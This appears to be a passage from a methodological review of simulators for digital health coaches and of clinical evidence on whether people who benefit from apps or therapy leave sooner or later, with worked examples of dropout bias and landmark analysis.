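Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, describe a simulator calibrated on an earlier trial and the coach for ADAPT, a nine-month trial due to start in autumn 2026. The coach will serve 75 participants and decide twice a day, from Monday to Saturday, whether to suggest some activity. It is meant to improve how people feel about being active, as measured by a weekly survey.

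Experts drew up a diagram of which variables affect which. It gives a suggestion two routes to a person's feelings about activity:

- The benefit route runs through how much they expect to enjoy activity and how much they walk, and reaches their feelings the following week.
- The burden route runs through their app use, Fitbit wear and survey answers to how useful they find the app the following week. That in turn affects their expectations and walking, and reaches their feelings a week later still.

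Whether people complete the weekly survey depends on how useful they find the app. Liu and colleagues assume that, given perceived usefulness and the observed history, completing the survey carries no further information about a person's feelings. This does not make the people who answer typical of everyone. Write *Y* for feelings about activity, *U* for perceived usefulness, and let *J* be 1 for people who answer and 0 for the rest. Leaving the history aside, if *Y* and *J* are independent given *U*, then

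Cov(*Y*, *J*) = Cov(E[*Y* | *U*], P(*J* = 1 | *U*)).

The right-hand side is positive whenever people who find the app more useful both feel better about activity and answer more often. The burden route can produce this pattern. Too many suggestions in week 1 make the app seem less useful in week 2. This makes people feel worse about activity by week 3, and if the app still seems less useful, they are also less likely to answer the survey. People harmed by the suggestions are therefore missing more often, so the dependence between benefit and non-response is negative.

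Suppose half the participants find the app useful, score 1 on average, and answer 90% of the time. The other half don't find it useful, score 0 on average, and answer 50% of the time. The average score is 0.50 over everyone but 0.64 over those who answer, even though those who answer are representative of their half. An analyst who knew which half each person was in could fully correct the average.

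In practice, nobody records perceived usefulness directly. Liu and colleagues estimate it from app use, Fitbit wear, survey completion and answers about how helpful the app is. If 20% of the people that such an estimate placed in the first half belonged in the second, that group's true average would be 0.80, but the average among those who answered would be 0.88, so the correction would remove only part of the bias. The signal is too weak for the coach to relearn the estimation formula for each person, so the formula will stay fixed during the trial and any error in it would persist.

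The assumption rules out people who skip a survey because activity felt unpleasant that week, whatever they think of the app. They resemble the patient in the earlier example who stops logging mood because their mood has worsened. Missing a survey is also much less final than deleting an app, since a participant can skip one week and answer the next.

Liu and colleagues also consider a reward that includes perceived usefulness, adding γ*U*(next week) − *U*(this week) to each week's reward, where γ is the rate at which the coach discounts later weeks. In an endless run, the additions cancel except for the starting value, so they don't change which policy is best. But if a user leaves after *W* weeks, they sum to γ^*W* × *U*(*W*) − *U*(0), and the first term depends on the coach. A simulator in which users can leave would need to set usefulness to zero when they do. Otherwise, the coach would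 receive a bonus that depends on when users leave and how useful they find the app at that point.

### An engagement state with no exit

Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, model patients who receive at most one treatment recommendation a day and may or may not follow it. Each patient has an engagement level *x*, which represents their capacity to follow advice. For a single treatment, the equations are

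*x*(tomorrow) = *a* × *x*(today) + *b* × (recommended today) + *c* × (followed today) + noise

P(follows a recommendation) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*x* + *μ*))).

The number *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how long engagement persists. A negative *b* means recommendations are a burden even if the patient ignores them. A positive *c* means following advice builds a habit, and a negative *c* means it tires the patient. The last parameter, *μ*, sets how readily the patient follows this treatment at a given level of engagement.

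The sign of *c* can decide the sign of the dependence. Compare two patients who differ only in *μ*, with daily recommendations, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0. Ignoring chance, they settle at these levels:

| | Engagement, *μ* = 0 | Follows advice, *μ* = 0 | Engagement, *μ* = 1 | Follows advice, *μ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following builds a habit, *c* = 0.1 | 0.66 | 66% | 0.87 | 87% |
| Following is tiring, *c* = −0.1 | −0.40 | 40% | −0.60 | 60% |

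In both rows, the patient with the higher *μ* follows more advice and so presumably benefits more. That patient is more engaged than the other in the first row and less engaged in the second. If a developer added a rule that patients with low engagement leave, the dependence between benefit and dropout would be negative in the first cohort and positive in the second.

The published model has no such rule. Pulick and colleagues prove that engagement stays within fixed limits, so the chance of following a recommendation never falls to zero. In the example, if noise never exceeds 0.2 in either direction, engagement can't fall below −3. A patient with *μ* = 0 then always has at least a 4.7% chance of following the day's advice, and at least a 77% chance of following some advice in any 30 days. The paper's proofs about how fast an algorithm can learn rely on these limits.

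Pulick and colleagues also assume that the app measures engagement through short daily questionnaires, with no missing data. A patient who follows 5% of recommendations seems unlikely to answer a questionnaire every day, so the assumption is weakest for the patients closest to leaving.

The UCB-BOLD paper tested its algorithm on synthetic patients from a statistical model fitted to a trial that encouraged office workers to sit less. Simple rules, or choosing whatever worked best that day, were good enough for some types of patient, but planning for future engagement made a large difference for others. The paper compared methods by regret, the reward lost relative to the best possible policy. Averaged over the worst outcomes, UCB-BOLD's regret was a half to a third of the next-best method's. No synthetic patient can leave, so that average includes all of the worst outcomes. In a cohort with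 dropout, the patients with those outcomes might leave first, and an average over active users could hide much of the difference between the algorithms.

### The simulators compared

If a language model plays the users, there may be no equations that show how benefit and leaving are linked. The link then depends on how the developer describes each user to the model and on what allows a user to end the conversation, so the developer has to run the cohort and measure the link.

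In the table, the sign refers to the dependence between benefit and leaving, or between benefit and disengagement where the model has no exit.

| Simulator | How leaving enters | Implied sign | Can a developer vary the link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karine and colleagues | Run ends when disengagement risk reaches 1 | None between users, who are identical | Only by rewriting the equations |
| Karine and Marlin | Run ends when the risk passes 0.99 | None built in; an adaptive coach can create one | Indirectly, by pooling runs with different error rates |
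| Gao and colleagues | Never; engagement can fall to a floor | Whatever the 42 real users' data contain | Only after adding an exit |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Never; disengaged users tend to score 0 | Negative, partly by definition | No; the settings change only the size and timing of the benefit |
| Liu and colleagues | Missed weekly surveys, which depend on perceived usefulness | None given usefulness and history; negative overall if suggestions are a burden | Yes, through the strength of the burden route |
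| Pulick and colleagues | Never; patients follow less advice as engagement falls | Negative or positive, depending partly on whether following advice builds a habit or is tiring | Yes, through *c* and *μ*, but leaving itself needs an added exit |

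## Do people who are not benefiting leave sooner?

Some of these simulators make users disengage when the coach does little for them, and most published studies that compare leavers with stayers report the same pattern. In many of those studies, though, the method would produce a negative correlation between improvement and dropout even if leaving had nothing to do with progress. They also measure how much people improved, rather than how much of that improvement the treatment caused.

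### The Brighten trials

The most direct evidence on mental health apps comes from the Brighten study, two American trials run entirely by smartphone. Participants with symptoms of depression received a problem-solving app, a therapeutic video game, or a control app with daily health tips. For twelve weeks, they also received questionnaires through a separate study app, including the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression scale scored from 0 to 27. The PHQ-9 arrived weekly for the first four weeks and every two weeks after that.

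Hamitouche, Barkat and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Indicators of Adherence and Retention in Adults*, reanalysed the data to see who kept answering. Of about 2,200 participants, 1,108 completed nothing after the baseline assessment. The researchers classed the rest as improvers if their latest PHQ-9 score was at least 5 points below their first, and as non-improvers otherwise. Improvers completed an average of 50.7% of their questionnaires, and non-improvers 42.6%.

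In the main analysis of dropout, which covered 661 people, the median improver answered their last PHQ-9 on day 70 and the median non-improver on day 49. At any given point in the trial, improvers who were still answering were about 22% less likely to stop than non-improvers (hazard ratio 0.78, 95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.91).

### More time to qualify

Hamitouche and colleagues classified people by their last questionnaire, which is a problem because someone who answered for ten weeks had eight more weeks to improve by 5 points than someone who stopped after two.

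Suppose a coin toss decides whether each of 1,000 users leaves after week 2 or week 10. By week 2, 20% of users have improved by 5 points, and by week 10, 50% have. Classifying everyone by their last score gives these groups:

| | Left after week 2 | Left after week 10 | Average stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvers | 100 | 250 | 7.7 weeks |
| Non-improvers | 400 | 250 | 5.1 weeks |

Improvers appear to stay 2.6 weeks longer, although progress had no influence on who left.

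This bias is large enough to produce the Brighten result by itself. Suppose every user has a 10% chance of leaving each week, whatever their progress, and the share who have improved by 5 points rises steadily from 40% in week 1 to 55% in week 12. Comparing improvers with non-improvers by their last score then gives a hazard ratio of 0.78, the same as the published figure. The assumed rise is plausible for Brighten, where PHQ-9 scores fell by an average of about 0.24 points a week. The published ratio is therefore weak evidence of any link between improvement and dropout, though the match doesn't prove that the true ratio was 1.

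Hamitouche and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that non-improvers who stopped answering early may have improved afterwards.

### Landmark analysis

A landmark analysis avoids the bias by classifying everybody at the same time, so that staying longer can't change which group a user is in. The analyst chooses a week, say week 4, and excludes everyone who has already left. The analyst then divides the remaining users into two groups by how much they have improved so far, and compares how quickly the groups leave after that.

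In the example with a 10% weekly hazard, 44% of users still active at week 4 are improvers. Improvers and non-improvers then each lose 10% of their members a week, so the hazard ratio is 1, which is correct. In the coin-toss example, an analyst who classifies all 1,000 users at week 2, just before the first departures, gets 200 improvers and 800 non-improvers. Half of each group then leaves at once and half stays until week 10.

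The method excludes people who leave before the landmark. An earlier landmark excludes fewer people but allows less time to see whether they are improving. A single score is also noisy, so some people end up in the wrong group, which usually pulls the hazard ratio towards 1.

Hamitouche and colleagues compared scores on the same dates, though they didn't run a landmark analysis. They split the people who had answered anything after baseline into high-completion and low-completion halves. PHQ-9 scores averaged 1.29 points worse in the low-completion half, but both halves improved at a similar rate. On the PHQ-2, a two-question version sent daily, the high-completion half improved faster.

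### What else is in the Brighten figure

Even an unbiased hazard ratio from this study would describe people who stop answering questionnaires rather than using an app. The study had no data on how much participants used the treatment apps, and because the trials paid participants, some may have kept answering after they stopped using the app.

The comparison also pools all three apps. People with the control app completed the most questionnaires. Those asked to play the video game six times a week completed fewer than those asked to use the problem-solving app once a week. If the more demanding apps worked better, pooling would hide some of any negative link within each app. If they worked worse, it could create a negative link that no single app had. Hamitouche and colleagues list demographics, trial version and average scores on other questionnaires as adjustments, but not the assigned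 app.

Half the participants left before anyone could measure their improvement. They started out only slightly more depressed than the rest, with an average PHQ-9 score of 14.4 compared with 13.9. A developer who applies the ratio of 0.78 from the first day of a simulation is using it for early departures, which the study did not cover.

### Face-to-face therapy

Therapists see larger differences between people who finish treatment and people who leave. *Implementation of Cognitive Therapy for PTSD in routine clinical care* (Ehlers, Grey and colleagues, 2013) followed 330 consecutive patients with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) at a London clinic. Every patient had a symptom score from their last session, including the 46 who dropped out, so no outcomes were missing. Only 4 of those 46 (8.7%) had a clinically significant response, which required a reliable fall in symptoms and a final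 score below a set cut-off. The paper reports the rate among completers as both 66.9% and 65.1%, and the second figure matches its total of 189 responders.

Dropouts attended fewer sessions, which could explain much of the gap in response rates. More than half of them left within three sessions, and they averaged 3.7 sessions, while completers averaged about 14. If the chance of responding rises in proportion to the number of sessions, and dropouts are as responsive to therapy as anyone else, about 17% of them, or 8 people, would have responded by the time they left, compared with 30 at the completers' rate. Four actually responded, but chance could easily explain the difference between 4 and 8. The proportional rule is only a guess, but it shows how misleading it is to compare people after 4 sessions with people after 14.

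The definition of dropout also widened the gap. Ehlers and colleagues counted patients as dropouts if they attended fewer than eight sessions, unless they and their therapist had agreed to stop. A patient who recovered in five sessions and agreed with the therapist to finish was counted as a completer. This definition is reasonable in a clinic, but it excludes patients who leave early because they are satisfied. An app that records only the date of last use would count them as dropouts.

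The clinic's data provide better evidence that dropout and poor response share causes. Of the patients with social problems such as unemployment or poor housing, 18.5% dropped out, compared with 7.2% of the others. Patients with these problems also improved less in a model that used data from all 330 patients. Dropout was also more common with therapists who were new to the treatment (18.1%, compared with 10.3%), and their patients tended to do slightly worse. A simulator could represent social problems as a lasting user trait and therapists' inexperience with the treatment as a difference between coaches.

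A survey of Scottish clinicians shows how much depends on what counts as dropout. Mc Glanaghy, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment as usual psychological therapy for complex post‐traumatic stress disorder*, asked 47 clinicians about their three most recently discharged patients with this condition. The clinicians rated how each patient had fared:

| How therapy ended | Patients | Rated improved |
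|---|---|---|
| Completed | 79 | 68 (86%) |
| Incomplete when sessions ended | 39 | 24 (62%) |
| Dropped out | 10 | 2 (20%) |

The gap in improvement rate between completers and dropouts is 66 percentage points. With only 10 dropouts, their true improvement rate could be from about 3% to 56%. If everyone in the bottom two rows counts as having left early, 26 of 49 leavers improved (53%), and the gap halves to 33 points.

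The clinicians made these ratings from memory and judgement, knowing how therapy had ended. They rated only 1 of the 79 completers as unchanged, compared with 6 of the 10 dropouts. Therapists may be reluctant to call a therapy complete until something has changed, or may remember completed cases more favourably. Either would create a link between completion and improvement.

The reasons people give for leaving are more direct evidence. In *Neural correlates of weighted reward prediction error during reinforcement learning*, Queirazza, Fouragnan and colleagues (2019) gave 37 people with depression a guided self-help course over the internet as part of a brain-imaging study. Eleven did not finish. Six had got worse and needed antidepressants, and the other five stopped because the course wasn't working.

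A negative dependence would produce this pattern, but the sample was very small. The dropouts were also much more depressed at the start, with an average score of 35, compared with 24 for those who later responded. Their severity may have made them both less likely to respond and more likely to leave. The study's response rates can't add to this evidence, because Queirazza and colleagues counted every dropout as a non-responder.

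### Early weight loss and later attendance

Weight-loss programmes are better suited to landmark analysis because they often weigh people on a schedule. In *Is drop-out from obesity treatment a predictable and preventable event?*, Colombo, Ferretti and colleagues (2014) studied 98 patients in a six-month diet programme at a clinic in Pavia, Italy. Twenty-one left in the first month and another 35 left later. After one month, completers had lost 3.1% of their weight on average, and non-completers 1.8%. After adjustment for a few other characteristics, each extra percentage point lost in the first month multiplied the odds of dropping out by 0.57 (interval 0.34 to 0.95).

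An odds ratio is further from 1 than the corresponding hazard ratio when many people leave. Of the 77 patients who got through the first month, 35 later dropped out. If that rate is typical, the odds ratio of 0.57 corresponds to a hazard ratio of about 0.64 per percentage point (interval 0.41 to 0.96). For two patients 1.3 points apart, the difference between the average completer and non-completer, the hazard ratio is 0.56 (interval 0.32 to 0.95).

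This design fixes the date of classification, so patients can't be counted as losing weight early just because they stayed longer. It does not rule out shared causes, since patients who follow the diet closely may lose more weight and also be more likely to keep appointments. The sample is small for a model with six predictors, and the clinic saw patients in person every month.

*Should providers encourage realistic weight expectations and satisfaction with lost weight* describes an even smaller study that supports the same conclusion. It followed 30 patients who had finished a liquid meal-replacement diet and were starting a maintenance programme. Seven of the 15 who had lost less weight on the diet later dropped out, compared with 1 of the 15 who had lost more. The odds ratio is 12.25, with an interval from 1.27 to 118, so the effect could be slight or enormous. Patients who were less satisfied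 with their loss, or who still expected to lose at least 9 kg, were also more likely to drop out. This fits the idea that people react to how their progress compares with what they wanted.

The link may also change over time. *Low-Carbohydrate Nutrition Counseling With Continuous Glucose Monitoring to Improve Metabolic Health* reports on 38 American veterans with diabetes. By week 4, the 33 who stayed had lost 4.9 kg on average, and the 5 who left had lost 0.5 kg. By week 12, the 27 who stayed had lost 9.9 kg and the 6 who left had lost 8.3 kg, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Eleven dropouts are too few to establish this pattern, but if a larger study found it, a simulator would need a strong negative dependence between response and dropout in the first month and a weak one later.

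### A large weight-loss app

A much larger study of an app found no sign that early weight loss helps predict who stays. In *Machine learning predicts weight change in a real-world digital health application*, Glasbrenner, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,714 German users of the company Oviva's twelve-week programme. They counted a user as retained if the app recorded any activity in each of weeks 9 to 12, and tested how well different kinds of information predicted retention.

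Accuracy here is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen retained user above a randomly chosen user who was not retained, so guessing scores 0.5. A model using age, sex, height, starting weight and target weight scored 0.81. Adding weight at week 4 left the score at 0.81, while adding app use in the first four weeks raised it to 0.90. However, weight at week 4 was very useful for predicting later weight loss.

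This can be consistent with the Pavia result, because this measure of accuracy is insensitive to modest links. Suppose half of the users respond early, and their hazard of leaving is 0.78 times that of the rest. Suppose also that 35% of the rest are retained and that early response is unrelated to the other predictors. By a standard approximation, knowing who responded early would raise the score from 0.810 to 0.812, which still rounds to 0.81. Even a hazard ratio of 0.5 would raise it only to about 0.82.

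Missing data would make a link even harder to detect. Only 16,701 of the 26,714 users recorded a weight at week 4, so Glasbrenner and colleagues estimated the missing weights from other variables. Those estimates contain little new information about how these users responded. The analysis also kept people who had already stopped using the app by week 4, whom a landmark analysis would exclude. These people are easy to identify from their inactivity in the first four weeks, which may account for some of the jump to 0.90.

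The starting score of 0.81 is doubtful too, and Glasbrenner and colleagues advise caution about it. Age was missing for 70% of users, and the score fell to 0.64 when the researchers left age out. Users who answered the optional age question were much more likely to record their weight at weeks 8 and 12, so the models may have relied mainly on whether users gave their age rather than on the age itself. The study is good evidence against a very strong link between early weight loss and retention, but it can't rule out one as strong as the Brighten figure.

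### When leaving comes before the poor result

Final outcomes are a poor guide to why people left, as research on weight-loss drugs illustrates. *Digital Engagement and Predictors of Semaglutide Persistence and Weight Loss* followed 191 patients with severe obesity who took semaglutide with digital support. After 48 weeks, the 142 who continued had lost an average of 14.6% of their weight, and the 49 who stopped had lost 3.9%. But people who stop the drug lose its effect, so stopping may have caused much of this difference.

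The recorded reasons support that reading. Twenty-one people stopped because of stomach or bowel side effects, and only four because they thought the drug was ineffective. The other 24 were lost to follow-up, so their reasons are unknown. Even if all 21 people who stopped because of side effects would have benefited at least as much as average by continuing, their final weights would make them look like non-responders.

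Using the last weight before someone stopped would not solve the problem. *Real-world, digital-first delivery of GLP-1 receptor agonist therapy in women* (Deanfield, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an average weight loss of 15.5% after six months in a digital programme for 8,127 British women on similar drugs, with 58% of that loss in the first three months. A woman who followed the average path but stopped at three months would have lost about 9%, so a comparison of last weights would make her look like a weak responder.

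### Smoking and physical activity

A strong negative link between response and dropout is plausible for smoking apps, because a person who has started smoking again may see little point in an app that counts smoke-free days. *A Mobile App to Aid Smoking Cessation*, an evaluation of the SmokeFree28 app, concludes that relapse was probably a main reason for leaving. Use fell along the same curve as relapse usually does, and almost the same number of people logged in on or after day 28 as reported not smoking.

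However, people had to open the app to report that they weren't smoking. Anyone who stopped using the app but stayed off cigarettes would be missing from both counts. The match between the two numbers therefore shows that few relapsed smokers kept using the app, but not how many successful quitters had left.

*Evaluation of the Tobbstop Mobile App for Smoking Cessation* (2020) recorded outcomes for both people who stopped using its app and people who continued. It defined good users as people who used the app for at least 90 days and opened it at least 90 times. Of the 39 users who had quit smoking after a year, 15 were good users (38.5%), compared with 11 of the 148 who had relapsed (7.4%). App use and quitting were measured over overlapping periods, so relapse may have made people leave, or using the app may have helped them quit. A landmark analysis could better separate these explanations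 by classifying people as smoking or not at, say, week 2 and then comparing how long each group kept the app.

Physical activity has the weakest evidence, although several of the simulators in the previous section are for walking coaches. *College Community–Based Physical Activity Support at a Public University* (2025) modelled how long people kept an activity app. The predictors tested were how often people used the app, how many friends and teammates they made, and personal characteristics such as their step goal. Only frequency of use remained in the final model. The study did not test whether people whose step counts rose early on stayed longer.

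*Adherence to and Engagement With an mHealth Physical Activity Intervention* (2026) examined how earlier participation related to later activity in people who had had a mild stroke. The odds of maintaining physical activity at six months were 12 times as high with high adherence to the programme (interval 2 to 73). A simulator's leaving rule requires the reverse relationship, between earlier gains in activity and later participation.

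Results from weight-loss programmes may not carry over to walking. Losing 5% of one's weight is easy to notice, and *Weight Loss Patterns and Outcomes Over 12 Months* cites a small study in which women's motivation rose when they lost that much and fell when they didn't. An extra 500 steps a day may be hard to notice among ordinary daily variation, so it might have less effect on whether someone keeps the app.

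### How strong a link the evidence supports

Pavia gives the most useful estimate from a study that fixed the date of classification. Its hazard ratio, for patients 1.3 percentage points apart in early weight loss, is 0.56 and could plausibly be from 0.32 to 0.95. The Oviva data make the strong end of that range unlikely for an app, but are compatible with anything from a moderate link to none. The Brighten ratio of 0.78 falls within the Pavia range, but the study's method of classifying improvers could have produced the same ratio with no link.

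If these hazard ratios applied to benefit in the two-type cohort, and the average weekly hazard still started at 10%, the active-user average after twelve weeks would be 0.58 with a ratio of 0.78 and 0.68 with a ratio of 0.56, compared with a true average of 0.50. The original figure of 0.79 came from a ratio of 0.33, which is at the extreme end of the Pavia interval.

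## Do people who improve early leave sooner?

Users who have got what they wanted from a coach have little reason to keep using it. If enough of them leave, benefit and leaving become positively correlated, and the average benefit among active users understates the coach's effect. Psychotherapy researchers have a model of this behaviour, and digital programmes provide some evidence for it.

### Two models of when therapy ends

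The dose–effect model treats therapy sessions like doses of a drug. More sessions cause more improvement, though each adds less than the one before. The best-known estimates come from a 1986 paper by Howard and colleagues. De Geest and Meganck (2019), in *How Do Time Limits Affect Our Psychotherapies?*, report its finding that about 50% of patients had measurably improved by session 8, and about 75% by session 26.

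*Beyond Usage Time* (Meyer, Betz and colleagues, 2026) describes a rival account, the good-enough-level model, citing a 2006 paper by Barkham, Stiles and colleagues. Under this model, people stay in therapy until they have improved enough for their own purposes, then stop. In the simplest version, a patient who wants to improve by *G* points and improves by *r* points a session leaves after *G*/*r* sessions. Suppose three patients each want a 10-point fall on the PHQ-9 depression scale and improve by 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625 points a session. They leave after 4, 8 and 16 sessions, so only the slowest improver is still in therapy at session 10.

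| | Dose–effect | Good-enough level |
|---|---|---|
| Total improvement of people who stay longer | Larger | About the same |
| Improvement by session 4, for people who will leave at session 6 or at session 16 | The same | Larger for those who will leave at session 6 |
| Total improvement divided by number of sessions | Falls in longer therapies, because later sessions add less | Falls in longer therapies, because slow improvers stay longer |

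The 1986 figures fit either model. Half of patients may improve by session 8 because eight sessions are a strong dose, or because half of patients improve quickly. De Geest and Meganck cite a criticism that much dose–effect research confuses whether different people need different amounts of therapy with whether similar people do better with more of it.

Comparing people's speed of improvement is more informative. According to De Geest and Meganck, two studies, one by Baldwin and colleagues, found that patients who had few sessions changed faster than those who had many. This supports the good-enough-level model. Researchers could test it more directly by assigning session limits at random, so that progress could not determine how long people stayed. But De Geest and Meganck's review suggests that a known limit also changes the therapy by putting pressure on both patient and therapist.

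### Evidence from 4,034 courses of therapy

Saxon, Firth and Barkham (2016), in *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors*, analysed the records of 4,034 patients in a British public therapy service, who each had between 2 and 20 sessions with one of 61 therapists. Typical improvement on the PHQ-9 rose by about a point per session up to session 7, then levelled off at around 9 points. The rise fits the dose–effect model, and the plateau fits either model. The service could supply only first and last scores, so Saxon and colleagues could not compare how fast short-stay and long-stay patients improved over the same sessions.

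The 1,262 patients who left without completing therapy had improved by 2.9 points on average, and 12% had recovered. The 2,772 who completed it had improved by 8.5 points, and 60% had recovered. Non-completers had a median of four sessions and completers eight. Patients improved by about a point per session up to the seventh, so the difference in sessions would account for roughly 3 of the 5.6 points between the groups. The rest suggests that non-completers were also improving more slowly, which is a negative link between rate of improvement and dropout.

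Saxon and colleagues' percentages imply that about 1,306 of the patients whose therapy ended before session 8 had completed it, and about 1,097 had not. The service generally offered 8 to 12 sessions, so the 1,306 finished early by its standards. Some of them probably left because they were satisfied with their improvement, as the good-enough-level model predicts, although completing therapy doesn't prove that a patient improved.

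The differences between therapists don't fit the simplest version of the model, in which everyone wants the same improvement and so finishes sooner with a more effective therapist. Patients of the eight most effective therapists improved by an average of 9.9 points, compared with 4.2 for patients of the ten least effective. But they attended a median of seven sessions, compared with six, and fewer of them left without completing therapy (26.5% compared with 33.9%). Saxon and colleagues identified the best therapists by their results, which an extra session would have improved, but only by about 0.4 points. People who improve quickly may therefore leave a given coach sooner, even though a better coach keeps people longer.

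### People who stop internet therapy

Mathiasen, Riper and colleagues (2018), in *Guided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Adult Depression and Anxiety*, studied 203 patients at a Danish clinic that combines online programmes with support from a psychologist. They defined completion as finishing at least five of six modules for depression or eight of nine for anxiety. By this standard, 38% of the depression patients and 60% of the anxiety patients did not complete treatment.

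| | Completers' improvement | Non-completers' improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9, 0 to 27) | 7.4 points, *d* = 1.1 | 4.4 points, *d* = 0.7 |
| Anxiety (GAD-7, 0 to 21) | 4.7 points, *d* = 1.1 | 3.2 points, *d* = 0.6 |

*d* is the improvement in standard deviations, and 0.6 or 0.7 is moderate to large. Completers still improved more, though the differences could be due to chance (p = 0.08 for depression and 0.09 for anxiety). Many people who stopped had improved, but the results don't show that improvement made them stop.

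In the anxiety programme, non-completers improved about two-thirds as much as completers. The reported average of 5.9 modules per patient implies that they took only about half as many modules. The good-enough-level model predicts this, but the same pattern would appear if the early modules produced most of the improvement. The clinic had no control group, so some of the improvement in both groups may have happened without treatment.

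Differences in starting severity could also produce a positive link between improvement and dropout in these data. Patients who started with more severe anxiety tended to improve more, and each extra point on their starting score multiplied their odds of not completing by 1.08 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.16). However, high starting scores tend to fall even without treatment, so these patients may not have benefited more from the programme.

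Mathiasen and colleagues suggest that some patients stopped because they were satisfied, but did not ask the patients themselves. Lawler, Earley and colleagues interviewed 15 people who had left internet therapy in a British trial (*Dropout From an Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Intervention*, 2021). Five had felt ready to leave, eight had negative reasons, and two did not explain. One of the five left after two of eight modules and one progress review, saying she had got what she needed. The negative reasons included stressful circumstances, being in the wrong frame of mind and not being suited to online therapy.

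Of the 13 people who gave reasons, 38% were satisfied leavers, but with so few interviews the true share could be from 14% to 68%. Lawler and colleagues excluded anyone who had not finished a module, which removed the earliest leavers. They also warn that the people who agreed to an interview may have been unusually positive. At least one author is affiliated with SilverCloud Health, which developed the programmes.

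All five people who left satisfied reported that their symptoms had improved, but so did at least five of the eight who left for negative reasons. A falling symptom score before someone leaves is therefore weak evidence that they left satisfied.

### Use and improvement in a chatbot study

*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 305 American adults who used Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. Two of the four authors work for Slingshot, a third holds advisor shares in it, and the company helped fund the fourth's research. The study had no control group. Hull and colleagues used a statistical model to sort participants by their symptoms, social support and activity over ten weeks, then compared their use of the chatbot with changes in their PHQ-9 scores.

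| Group | Participants | Change in PHQ-9 for each extra day of use in a two-week period |
|---|---|---|
| Non-responders | 147 | 0.22 points higher (worse) |
| Improving | 129 | 0.14 points lower (better) |
| Rapid improving | 29 | About 0.27 points lower (better) |

The figures for the two improving groups combine the paper's coefficient for non-responders with each group's difference from it. Among people who were improving, heavier use went with faster improvement. Non-responders used the chatbot more in periods when they were doing worse, perhaps because they were distressed. Hull and colleagues compared use and improvement within the same two weeks, so these results don't show whether people stopped using the chatbot once they felt better. The model also formed the groups partly from the same PHQ-9 scores, which may have created some of the difference between the groups.

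The share of participants with at least one session fell from 97% in the first two weeks to 71% in weeks 5 and 6 and 43% in weeks 7 to 10. Average symptom scores among those still answering questionnaires did not worsen between weeks 6 and 10. This would be consistent with people leaving once they had improved and keeping their gains, but only 160 of the 305 participants answered at week 10.

Hull and colleagues also tested whether symptoms predicted who stopped answering questionnaires. Each extra point on a person's last PHQ-9 multiplied the odds of stopping by 1.03 (interval 0.96 to 1.10). For someone whose last score was 5 points lower, the odds would be 0.87 times as high (interval 0.61 to 1.25). This interval is compatible with lower scores going with moderately lower odds of stopping, no difference, or slightly higher odds. The study included only people who had completed at least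 one follow-up, so it cannot show why the earliest leavers stopped.

Meyer and colleagues argue that time spent in an app is a poor measure of dose, because people benefit by learning skills and using them outside the app. They cite an analysis in which one group used a programme heavily at first, quickly stopped, and improved more than groups with higher total use. If that pattern is common, a simulator that makes benefit proportional to time in the app will underestimate the benefit to some people who leave early. Three of the four authors work for GAIA, which makes digital therapeutics and funded the article. The company has an interest in the argument because the article objects to payment rules that count users as dropouts after a few inactive weeks.

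### Improvement the coach did not cause

In the good-enough-level model, people who improve faster leave sooner, whatever caused the improvement, but those who benefit more from treatment can leave later. Suppose two users of a depression app both leave once their scores have fallen by 10 points. One would improve by 2 points a week without the app's coach, which adds another 0.5, so she leaves after four weeks. The other improves by 1 point a week, entirely because of the coach, so he leaves after ten.

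The user who improves faster leaves first, so improvement correlates positively with leaving. But she gets only half as much benefit from the coach per week as the slower improver, so benefit correlates negatively with leaving. An average over active users will then overstate the coach's effect, even though everyone who left did so because they had improved.

### A null result from guided self-help

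Jenkins, Smith and Morgan (2020), in *Can early change in eating disorder psychopathology predict outcome in guided self-help*, found no clear link between early improvement and completing treatment. They studied 72 adults with binge eating who received a self-help book and up to ten short sessions with a trained facilitator. For 71 of them, there was enough data to tell whether their eating-disorder symptoms had clearly improved before session 6. Of the 17 early improvers, 14 (82.4%) completed treatment, compared with 40 of the other 54 (74.1%; p = 0.745).

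Of the early improvers, 65% were in remission at the end, compared with 9% of the rest. Early improvers also attended more sessions, an average of 9.6 compared with 8.7 for the others, which is the opposite of what the good-enough-level model predicts. The ten-session limit left little room for slow improvers to stay longer, though.

With only 17 dropouts among the 71 patients, the study is compatible with a wide range of effects. Early improvers had 0.61 times the odds of dropping out, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.15 to 2.45. If 26% of the other patients drop out, that interval corresponds to a dropout rate between 5% and 46% among early improvers. Under the hazard ratio of 0.56 from the Pavia weight-loss clinic, about 16% of early improvers would drop out. If the true rates were 26% and 16%, a study of this size would find a statistically significant difference less than one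 time in ten.

Jenkins and colleagues also counted four patients as completers because they had done well and agreed with their facilitator to stop early. As at the London PTSD clinic, the dropout count therefore excludes some patients who left satisfied.

### When the link changes sign

Disappointed users may leave earlier than satisfied ones. Someone can decide within a few days that a coach is annoying or useless, but improving enough to leave satisfied usually takes longer. The correlation between benefit and leaving could then be negative at first and positive later.

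Suppose a cohort has 500 responders, each with a weekly benefit of 1, and 500 non-responders with a benefit of 0. For the first four weeks, 20% of the remaining non-responders and 5% of the remaining responders leave each week. From week 5 the rates swap, because responders begin to reach their goals and the remaining non-responders have got used to the app.

| Weeks elapsed | Responders active | Non-responders active | Active-user average |
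|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 407 | 205 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 167 | 167 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 68 | 136 | 0.33 |

After eight weeks, two-thirds of each group have left, so the correlation between benefit and having left is zero, even though one group's weekly dropout rate is always four times the other's. A researcher who counted only who had left by week 8 would conclude that benefit and leaving are unrelated.

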